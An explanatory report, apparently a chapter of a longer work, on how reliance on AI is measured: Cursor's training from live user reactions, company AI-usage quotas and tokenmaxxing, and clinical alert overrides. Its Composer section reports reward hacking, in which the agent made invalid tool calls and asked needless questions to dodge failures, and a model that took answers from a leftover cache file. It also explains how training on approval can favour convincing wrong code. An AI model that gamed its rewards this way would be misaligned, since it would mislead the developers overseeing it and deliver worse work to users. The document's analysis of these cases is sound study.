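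C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that Cursor released the new model in September 2025. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Simply hiding suggestions that look likely to fail tends to reduce acceptances too, so this is a good result, and programmers had fewer interruptions. Neither figure measures whether the accepted code was correct more often.

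### When a wrong suggestion earns more

The simplified reward doesn't depend on whether the suggestion was right. In a hypothetical example, suggestion X is right 60% of the time, and users accept it 50% of the time. Suggestion Y is right only 40% of the time, but it looks convincing, so users accept it 70% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for X and 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 for Y, so training favours Y.

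At least 30 of every 70 acceptances of Y must be mistakes, because only 40 in 100 are right. The table shows one possible full breakdown.

| Per 100 times shown | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Right and accepted | 42 | 34 |
| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 36 |
| All accepted | 50 | 70 |
| Expected reward each time | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Here Y gives users correct code less often than X and unnoticed mistakes more than four times as often. If the training system could identify those mistakes and count them as rejections, X would score 0.42 − 0.25 = 0.17 and Y would score 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, putting X ahead of Y instead of behind it. But the system would have to identify the mistakes within two hours, and many bugs take far longer to appear.

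How strongly training pushes towards suggestions like Y depends on how well users check. The expected reward is the acceptance rate minus 0.25, so in the symbols of the earlier formula it is:

q × a + (1 − q) × e − 0.25

Suppose X is right 60% of the time (q), and users accept 70% of its correct suggestions (a) and 20% of its wrong ones (e). Raising its accuracy from 60% to 70% would add 0.05 to the expected reward. Making its wrong suggestions more convincing, so that users accept 30% of them instead of 20%, would add slightly less, 0.04.

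Now suppose users are careless and accept 77% of right answers and 61% of wrong ones, as people did in the question-answering experiment described earlier. Ten more points of accuracy then add only 0.016 to the reward, while ten more points of persuasiveness still add 0.04. Training will not necessarily make the model more persuasive, because making code correct may be easier than making wrong code convincing.

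Acceptance also depends on things that have little to do with the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), which uses large-scale industrial data, finds that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates, follow a longer interval between suggestions, and have less code before them. Whether a suggestion meets the 25% cutoff may therefore depend on the programmer, even when its chance of being right is the same. If the model can detect such differences from the code it is given, it will learn to show more suggestions to the people who accept most readily, who may well be the people who check least.

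### Composer: learning from edits and replies

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. Tab proposes the next edit, whereas Composer takes a request in plain language, then reads files, runs commands and changes the code by itself. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, so they used the reactions of real users instead.

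Each round starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions, which the system converts into rewards. After updating the model, Cursor runs a set of tests to check that the model has not become worse, and deploys it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test with users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
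| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three improved, the first two only slightly, but the post gives no sample size, margin of error or starting level.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor uses similar measures to test changes to the software around its models. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether they were satisfied. A user who pastes in an error message probably wasn't satisfied, while Heule and Katz take a user "moving on to the next feature" as a strong sign of success.

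Like Copilot's count of retained text, the Keep Rate doesn't detect mistakes that the user misses, because those mistakes stay in the code. The second measure doesn't detect them either, because a user who has missed a mistake also moves on to the next feature.

Live reactions are only part of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next version, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, with rewards for correct and concise code, style and communication. Where these tasks have good tests, training can penalise mistakes that a user would have missed. Cursor also tests code quality separately.

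### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer found ways to raise its reward without doing better work, and Jackson and colleagues describe two of them.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never lead to a negative reward. With Tab's simplified numbers, for example, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, while making an invalid call gives 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

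The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write could not lower the reward. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question instead. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop. The share of responses with edits was falling steeply and would have kept falling if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

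Both tricks exploit the option worth zero, which is also what makes Tab's reward useful. A completion tool learns from it to stay silent when it would be guessing, but an agent assigned a job can use it to avoid the hard parts.

An agent can also raise its persistence figure by avoiding hard edits. Suppose users ask for 80 easy edits, of which 95% would survive, and 20 hard ones, of which half would. An agent that attempts all of them has a persistence of 86%. One that attempts only the easy edits has a persistence of 95%, but it delivers ten fewer lasting edits. A rise in persistence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent makes edits, and Cursor's A/B results don't include that figure.

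Neither trick involves overreliance. A broken call or an unnecessary question is annoying, but it doesn't lead the user to trust wrong code.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from a live product, because every part of the data collection can have a loophole. But they argue that the model is less likely to get away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users of a live product are trying to get something done and will object, which alerts the developers to the flaw.

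Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* offers some support for this. In it, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment and try out tricks there. Such tricks would be of little use on a real project with a programmer waiting.

The two known hacks are weaker support than they appear. Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and the post doesn't mention complaints from users. Monitoring also works in simulations, without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature but instead recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools.

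The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues themselves say. This condition holds well for faults that users notice, such as a program that crashes or an agent that keeps asking questions. But when users miss a fault, they raise no objection for the model to learn from, and the evidence suggests that they miss many.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who develop software with AI, reports that 99.1% had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 78.5% said this had happened more than once or twice. Only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. People who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often (correlation 0.66). These figures are self-reported and exclude bugs that nobody has found yet.

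Of the 114 respondents to whom the question applied, 64.9% felt that their spending on AI was worth it. In the interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one engineer admitted to becoming lazy about security and no longer reading code line by line, but still thought the gain in productivity was worth more. Other interviewees disagreed about whether AI had made them less careful. Users can reasonably stay satisfied with a tool that causes occasional bugs, but their satisfaction then gives the tool's developer little information about those bugs.

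Security flaws are probably the hardest case, since vulnerable code can do everything the user asked. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites tests in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks. It also cites research in which developers rated AI code as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary. A user who believes this has no reason to send a dissatisfied reply.

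The speed of the cycle makes this worse. Users typically give Composer feedback within an hour of an edit, and Cursor can deploy a new version after five hours, so a bug that appears a week later comes too late for that round of training. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because the user will judge a complete result. That should make it easier to catch faults that show up when someone runs the program, but other faults may become harder to catch because the user will have far more code to read.

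### What is known about the resulting models

Experiments elsewhere have shown that training on human approval can make a model's errors harder to spot. Training on user reactions could therefore have made Cursor's models more misleading, though no published result shows that it did. A direct test would compare how many mistakes users accept from versions before and after the live training, but Cursor has not published one.

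The nearest figures come from later models and are weak evidence. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers a model built with Cursor and partly trained on anonymised data from Cursor users' work. On a test of whether the model asserts things it doesn't believe when under pressure, the dishonesty rate rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Sycophancy, measured as giving up a correct answer when the user confidently states a wrong one, rose from 0.01% to 0.04%. Both rates are low, and much else changed between the models. The card mentions human reward signals but doesn't specify whether they included live reactions, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* doesn't mention any.

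## Company quotas and leaderboards for AI use

Many employers have set quotas for AI use, ranked employees by it or considered it in performance reviews. News stories in 2026 described employees who inflated their figures, but these anecdotes don't establish how common this is. The best measurement of this comes from a Chinese medical-device company that required its staff to use an AI assistant and kept the text of every query they sent.

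### A quota of 200 queries a month

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the company in *When Less Is More*, where they refer to it by a pseudonym. In March 2025 the company gave its non-production employees an assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

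The chief executive's office then required all of them, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target received a warning the first time, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The quota applied to every branch from the same day, so Gong and colleagues had no comparison group and don't claim to have measured its effect on first use. It probably still accounts for much of the uptake, because twice as many people tried the assistant for the first time in April as in March. The number of first-time users would normally fall over time, since the keenest employees try a new tool first.

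Many of those who did use the assistant aimed for the quota of 200 queries a month. In a given month, 12% of users sent exactly 200 queries, and only 5% sent more than 220. Each working day early in the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but each of the last few days accounted for 7% or 8%. People who consulted the assistant only when they needed it would have no reason to stop at 200 or to use it most just before the deadline.

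The researchers also examined what people asked. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly duplicated one the same employee had sent earlier that month. A language model judged whether each query was off-task, given the employee's position and department, and its judgements agreed closely with those of three human readers on a sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were repeated, personal or off-task. This is only a rough measure of padding, because it includes repeats by people hoping for a better answer and misses reworded duplicates and sensible-looking work questions that nobody needed answered.

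### Halving the quota

After three months, branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches adopted it at once while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 kept the old target all year.

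This confusion gave Gong and colleagues a comparison they had lacked before:

effect of the lower quota = change in branches that switched − change over the same months in branches still at 200

The subtraction removes the effects of company-wide events, such as a holiday. This method is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption seems reasonable because their trends were similar before the switch, and neither a branch's staff make-up nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch.

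The lower quota cut use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of these, or about 90%. Other work-related queries fell by 2.7, a change that was not statistically significant, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 6. Queries scored as most relevant to the employee's work rose by 11.5.

| Behaviour of employees who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
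|---|---|---|
| Sent exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than a tenth over the target | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

As the table shows, people still aimed for the quota after it was lowered, but more of them exceeded it. Employees who had tried the assistant voluntarily before the quota had also padded their usage, and they too sent fewer junk queries once it was lower.

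Sales staff sold 7% more under the lower quota, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 13%. The researchers could see individual results only for these employees, more than 500 people in eight branches. Removing any one branch changed the estimate little. It is less clear why sales rose. If a junk query takes two minutes, sending 29 fewer a month saves about an hour, less than 1% of working time, which seems too little to explain the increase. Gong and colleagues suggest that sales staff may also have used the assistant better, or avoided a rush to fill the quota at the end of the month, but they can't separate these explanations with their data. The result is good evidence that the extra queries weren't helping, but weaker evidence that they lowered sales by 7%.

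The logs record what employees asked, but not whether they used the answers. The study therefore measures how people inflated a count, but not how often anyone trusted a wrong answer. An employee who sends the same question five times wastes time and computing power without misleading anyone. A query quota doesn't reward people for following the answers, whereas the care-management company naviHealth set its staff targets for agreeing with a prediction.

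### What token spending measures

Software companies often count tokens instead of queries because model providers charge by the token. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokens that 404 JetBrains engineers used in coding agents over five weeks with their commits, the sets of changes they saved to a shared project. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, had set its engineers no spending target, so its records give a fair idea of how well token counts track output when staff have little reason to inflate them.

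In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. The relation is roughly:

commits are proportional to tokens^0.13

Doubling token use is associated with about 9% more commits (2^0.13 ≈ 1.09), though the estimate ranges from 2% to 25%. A tenfold increase is associated with about 35% more. Engineers chose how many tokens to use, so a demanding project may have raised both their token use and their commits. Requiring someone to double their token use might well produce less than a 9% increase in commits.

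Token counts are even less useful for comparing one person's week with another's. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, a week at the 90th percentile of token use consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. Much of the difference came from individual habits, and the heaviest users stayed largely the same over the five weeks. A manager who ranked engineers by tokens would mainly learn who liked working with agents.

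Agents add to the spread because they re-send the earlier conversation and the files they have read at each step. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received, so long sessions become expensive even if the agent writes very little. The choice of model also matters, since weeks on a newly released model used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits.

Commits are also an incomplete measure of work. In a separate survey of JetBrains staff, technical employees had used their coding agent for tasks other than writing code, such as data analysis, brainstorming and planning, in 89% of the evaluations that covered its use. Someone with a high token count and few commits may have spent the week investigating a hard problem or making no progress, and the token count would look the same either way.

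Dividing tokens by commits doesn't solve this. A week with twice an engineer's usual commits used only about 1.2 times the tokens, so tokens per commit fell by about 40% (1.2 / 2 = 0.6). The engineer would look more efficient in any busy week, even if they used the agent exactly as before.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated what might happen if people tried to maximise the count. They used language models as stand-ins for employees, each supervising a second model that did the work. They told some stand-ins to keep the interaction going and use more tokens, and others to get a correct result cheaply. On a set of real software bugs, the results were:

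| Instruction to the stand-in employee | Tokens per task | Bugs fixed | Hard bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use more tokens | 21,100 | 48.8% | 39.8% |
| Get a correct result cheaply | 9,400 | 48.2% | 25.0% |

Overall, the thrifty stand-ins did almost as well with less than half the tokens, but they did much worse on hard bugs because they sometimes stopped before making a useful revision. A company that tells everyone to save tokens could lose some of its most valuable work. The experiment compares two sets of instructions and doesn't show that a real quota would make people behave like the first group.

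Xu and colleagues separate whether the employee accepts the work from whether it is correct, so a defect that gets through is a case of overreliance. They propose paying employees for independently verified results and fining them for approving defects. An employee would have the same incentive to check as the company if:

chance that an audit catches the defect × fine = damage the defect does

If a defect costs $10,000 and audits catch one in ten, the fine would have to be $100,000, which no employee would reasonably accept. More frequent audits would allow a smaller fine, but the company would then do much of the checking itself. A token quota rewards people for using AI but gives them no reason to check its output. The proposal is more useful for identifying that missing incentive than as a pay scheme.

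### Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

By spring 2026, programmers had a word for running up AI use for its own sake: tokenmaxxing. Meta and Amazon became the best-known examples.

In late 2025 Meta told its workers that it would grade them on their "AI-driven impact". According to WIRED, this in practice meant assessing how much they used chatbots and agents to improve their daily work, and heavier users tended to receive labels such as "AI Native". Separately, an employee built a leaderboard of token use on the company's internal network, where users could compete for titles such as "Token Legend". Fortune (2026) put total use at 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't make the top 250. The leaderboard came down after the press reported on it.

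Amazon's official goal was for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, according to the Miami Herald. The goal covered AI tools in general, but senior executives had recommended Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool. A group of employees also built KiroRank, an unofficial leaderboard of token use. In May, Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) described staff using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary tasks and increase their token counts.

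Amazon said that usage statistics would not affect performance evaluations. According to Tom's Hardware, several employees still believed that managers were watching the numbers, and one spoke of "perverse incentives". If staff don't believe an employer's assurances about how it will use such figures, just collecting them can create some of the pressure of a quota.

Amazon closed KiroRank that month. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff in a message, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to HR Brew. The newsletter The State of AI reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had said almost the same in an April memo and had added that token use alone did not measure impact.

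Cost was an important reason for the change of mood. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that by July many companies were trying to spend less. A Bain consultant said her large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. Agarwal and colleagues note that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and that its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and finished features "is not there yet". Microsoft also limited its engineers' spending, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

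In September, Meta told employees that their evaluations would no longer depend on how much they used AI. Gizmodo reports that the change covered both token counts and dashboards of AI adoption. But employees told WIRED that their token consumption was still surging as they tested a new agent called Hatch. Employees may have padded some of their earlier usage, but they evidently had other reasons to use the tools.

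Meta's old metrics are still in dispute because of its layoffs in May. Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026) reports that about two dozen employees sued in July, alleging that the layoffs penalised people on medical or parental leave, who could not build up their usage. Meta disputes the allegations. Whatever the court decides, a monthly usage total depends on how many days someone was at work, so an employer that uses one needs to adjust for absence.

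Amazon's position is more mixed. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo by a senior engineer at the company published on 27 October, calls token use and adoption of AI tools "deeply flawed" metrics because they are disconnected from what matters. But it also says that these metrics correlate well with the outputs Amazon cares about, and it allows teams to keep using them. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that managers using these metrics should ask the lightest tenth of users why they use AI so little, and check whether the heaviest tenth are producing correspondingly more. If an engineer finds that AI doesn't help, the memo calls this "a finding, not a failing" and says the engineer should document the reason.

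This is a sensible use of a weak measure, because a surprising number leads to a conversation instead of a penalty. It will work only if employees believe they won't be penalized for a low number, and in May some of their colleagues evidently didn't believe that.

### From padding to unchecked work

Companies had good financial reasons to act against padding, because they were billed for the wasted tokens. Work accepted without checking may go unnoticed until it fails, so the retreat from tokenmaxxing is weak evidence about whether usage targets had also made people careless.

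Padding and overreliance can overlap. *Token Maxing*, a summary of reporting by the software writer Gergely Orosz, quotes an engineer who asked an agent to summarise documentation instead of reading it, even though the agent answered questions about it badly. If the engineer ignores the summary, the request only pads their usage figures. If they write code based on it, the target has led them to replace a reliable source with an unreliable one, and they may not notice the resulting mistake despite knowing that the agent is often wrong.

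Some Amazon employees link the pressure to use AI with worse work. One engineer told The Guardian that it had led to "worse quality code, but also just more work for everyone". The Guardian also cites Financial Times reporting on outages at Amazon involving AI tools. Amazon blamed the outages on an employee rather than AI.

Amazon's reply doesn't rule out overreliance, which is by definition a human error. An employee who mistakenly lets a tool make a harmful change may have trusted the tool too much. But blaming the usage target would require evidence that the employee would have checked more carefully without the target. The fact that the outages came after the target doesn't establish this, and large software services had outages long before AI wrote any of their code.

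Poor AI output also reaches colleagues in companies without a target. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, who had made AI use a baseline expectation, complained in September of "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that other people have to sort out. Since JetBrains had the same problem without a mandate, Shopify's experience is weak evidence that mandates cause it.

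The most detailed evidence on checking comes from a company that set a target for output instead of usage. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

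The firm reached its goal in the tenth month. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Engineers could have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues conclude that most of the added work was real, but acknowledge that their checks don't measure how valuable it was.

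Review didn't keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from 11 to 99 (32% of the new total), a roughly ninefold increase, even though reviewers looked at more than twice as many as before (211 against 89). Many of those reviews were brief, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without comment while writing no more comments than before.

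People are checking less, but this doesn't yet prove overreliance. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Automated review may have caught some of what people missed, and some of the old human reviews may have added little. Reversals, though, only reveal faults that someone notices fairly soon. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

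The study also can't fully separate the effects of the target from those of the tools. Developers produced more when they began using AI and as they used it more, but their output changed only slightly at the date of the mandate. AI would probably have strained the reviewers even without a target, as Chen and Stratton's data on other firms also suggest. The target made matters worse in one respect, because it counted merged pull requests without measuring how carefully people reviewed them. Managers who watched only that number would have seen a success and missed the decline in human review.

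### When more use goes with better work

There is a good case for measuring AI use despite these problems. Staff may ignore a helpful tool because they are busy or learning it takes effort. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, argues that tracking use can help overcome this inertia. The medical-device company's experience supports the argument for first use, since most of its staff left alone a tool that could save them time until the company insisted. The lower quota did not discourage newcomers either, since first-time use rose briefly when branches adopted that quota.

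A quota is most useful for getting employees past their first few attempts. After that, an employer learns more from asking what they used the tool for. Agarwal and colleagues suggest counting how many employees use agents on most working days, which doesn't rise merely because someone runs a longer session or switches to a more expensive model. Employees could still pad this count, but they would gain less by sending the same query a hundred times.

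Heavy AI use was associated with higher output at the firm He and colleagues studied. The heaviest quarter of users came to produce about three times as many pull requests as before, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. This seems to support Amazon's view that usage correlates with output, and it may be consistent with the weak relation at JetBrains. He and colleagues followed people from before they adopted AI until long afterwards, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compared ordinary weeks among people who already used it. Learning to work with an agent may help a great deal even if spending more tokens in a particular week does not. But productive people may use AI more because they have more work to do, so He and colleagues treat the differences between heavy and light users as descriptive.

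*Generative AI at Work*, a 2025 study of customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, makes a stronger case for following AI advice, as opposed to merely using the tool. The company they studied gave its human support agents an assistant that suggested replies to customer chats. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average, and agents who followed its suggestions more closely gained more. Adherence looks like a sign of overreliance in other settings, but here it went together with a real improvement in the work.

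There is good evidence that access to the assistant caused the average gain. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting, much as Gong and colleagues compared branches. The evidence that following more suggestions caused larger gains is weaker, because nobody assigned agents to follow more or fewer. Agents who followed more may have gained as a result, or they may have received better suggestions, handled more routine questions or been readier to learn.

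Suppose a manager wants to set a target for how many AI suggestions employees accept. Ana answers routine questions, and 90 of every 100 suggestions she sees are right. She accepts 80, nearly all of them good, and her work improves a lot. Ben handles unusual complaints, where only 50 of every 100 suggestions are right. He accepts 45 and gains less. The manager might conclude that Ben should accept 80 as well, but at least 30 of those would be wrong, since only 50 are right. Ben accepts fewer suggestions because the assistant is less accurate on his cases, and the target would make him rely on it too much.

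The study's results also differed by experience. Newer and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but their quality declined slightly. The suggestions are based on what good agents do, so a novice who follows them will often replace a worse answer with a better one. An expert has less to gain and may already have had a better reply in mind. A team-wide adherence target would push both groups to follow more suggestions, although the experts might serve customers better by rejecting more.

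## Clinical decision support: override rates and wrong advice

Hospitals were measuring how people respond to automated advice long before language models existed. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, a clinical decision support system checks the order against a set of rules and the patient's record. It shows an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug, the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys, or the drug interacts badly with another one. Some alerts are pop-ups that the doctor must answer before continuing, while others are lines of text that the doctor can ignore. If the doctor keeps the original order, that counts as an override.

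Hospitals and researchers have long used the override rate to judge clinical decision support systems, because the software records overrides automatically and an alert that doctors dismiss can't prevent an error. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. One explanation is alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could have prevented harm. But a doctor who dismisses a false alarm has done the right thing, so a high override rate may mean only that the alerts are bad.

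### When doctors are right to override

To find out which overrides were mistakes, researchers had pharmacists, doctors or nurses compare them with patients' records and clinical guidelines. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share depended heavily on the type of alert, as in a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues:

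| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would have treated the two kinds of alert alike.

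In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues cite, inappropriate overrides led to 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 overridden alerts, compared with 2.7 for appropriate ones. But clinicians who override alerts often aren't necessarily careless. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts. Experts judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate.

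Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, also judged the alerts themselves. They reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and found only 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts (92.9%) and responded appropriately to 353 of the 382. The main problem was the alerts, though a manager might have seen the override rate as a failure by the doctors. The doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, which suggests some fatigue.

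The hospital's logs also greatly overstated acceptance. They listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but doctors had often withdrawn an order and entered the same one again within 48 hours. Once Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, at most 27 acceptances remained. The doctors had been counted as compliant without changing the treatment, much like an employee who accepts a suggestion and deletes it a minute later. The 92.9% override rate doesn't apply to the whole hospital, because the researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often about which responses were appropriate.

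A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a system shows 100 alerts, 10 of them useful, and doctors act on 9 of the useful alerts and 2 of the others, for an override rate of 89%. The hospital could switch off 80 useless alerts. If doctors then acted on 9 of the 10 useful alerts and 1 of the 10 useless ones, the override rate would fall to 50%. It would also fall to 50% if the hospital kept every alert and pressed doctors to comply, so that they acted on 9 useful alerts and 41 useless ones. Doctors would make 1 unnecessary change to a patient's treatment in the first case and 41 in the second.

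Clinicians sometimes follow wrong automated advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. It also cites a study in which false alerts during electronic prescribing increased the total number of prescribing errors.

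### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

Hospital records rarely allow a clean comparison between right and wrong advice, so some researchers have planted the errors themselves. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

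| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy partly reflects the benefit of correct suggestions, so it overstates how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The review adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice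 more often, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help.

A 30% error rate is high for a clinical product, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. In real use, rarer errors would do less damage overall, but clinicians might be less alert to them.

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed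 advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The course therefore didn't fully protect physicians from wrong advice, even though they were free to ignore the model. It may still have helped, but both groups took it, so the trial can't show whether it did. As in the mammogram study, the comparison group received good advice rather than working alone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a more recent simulation, tested a voice-based system that made suggestions during the consultation, while physicians were still forming their opinion. It too reports a sign of overreliance. It also cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Clinicians can evidently follow bad advice and neglect good advice from the same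 kind of tool, so a programme to increase adherence might correct the neglect of good advice but lead clinicians to follow bad advice more often.

### AI Consult in Kenya: the first version

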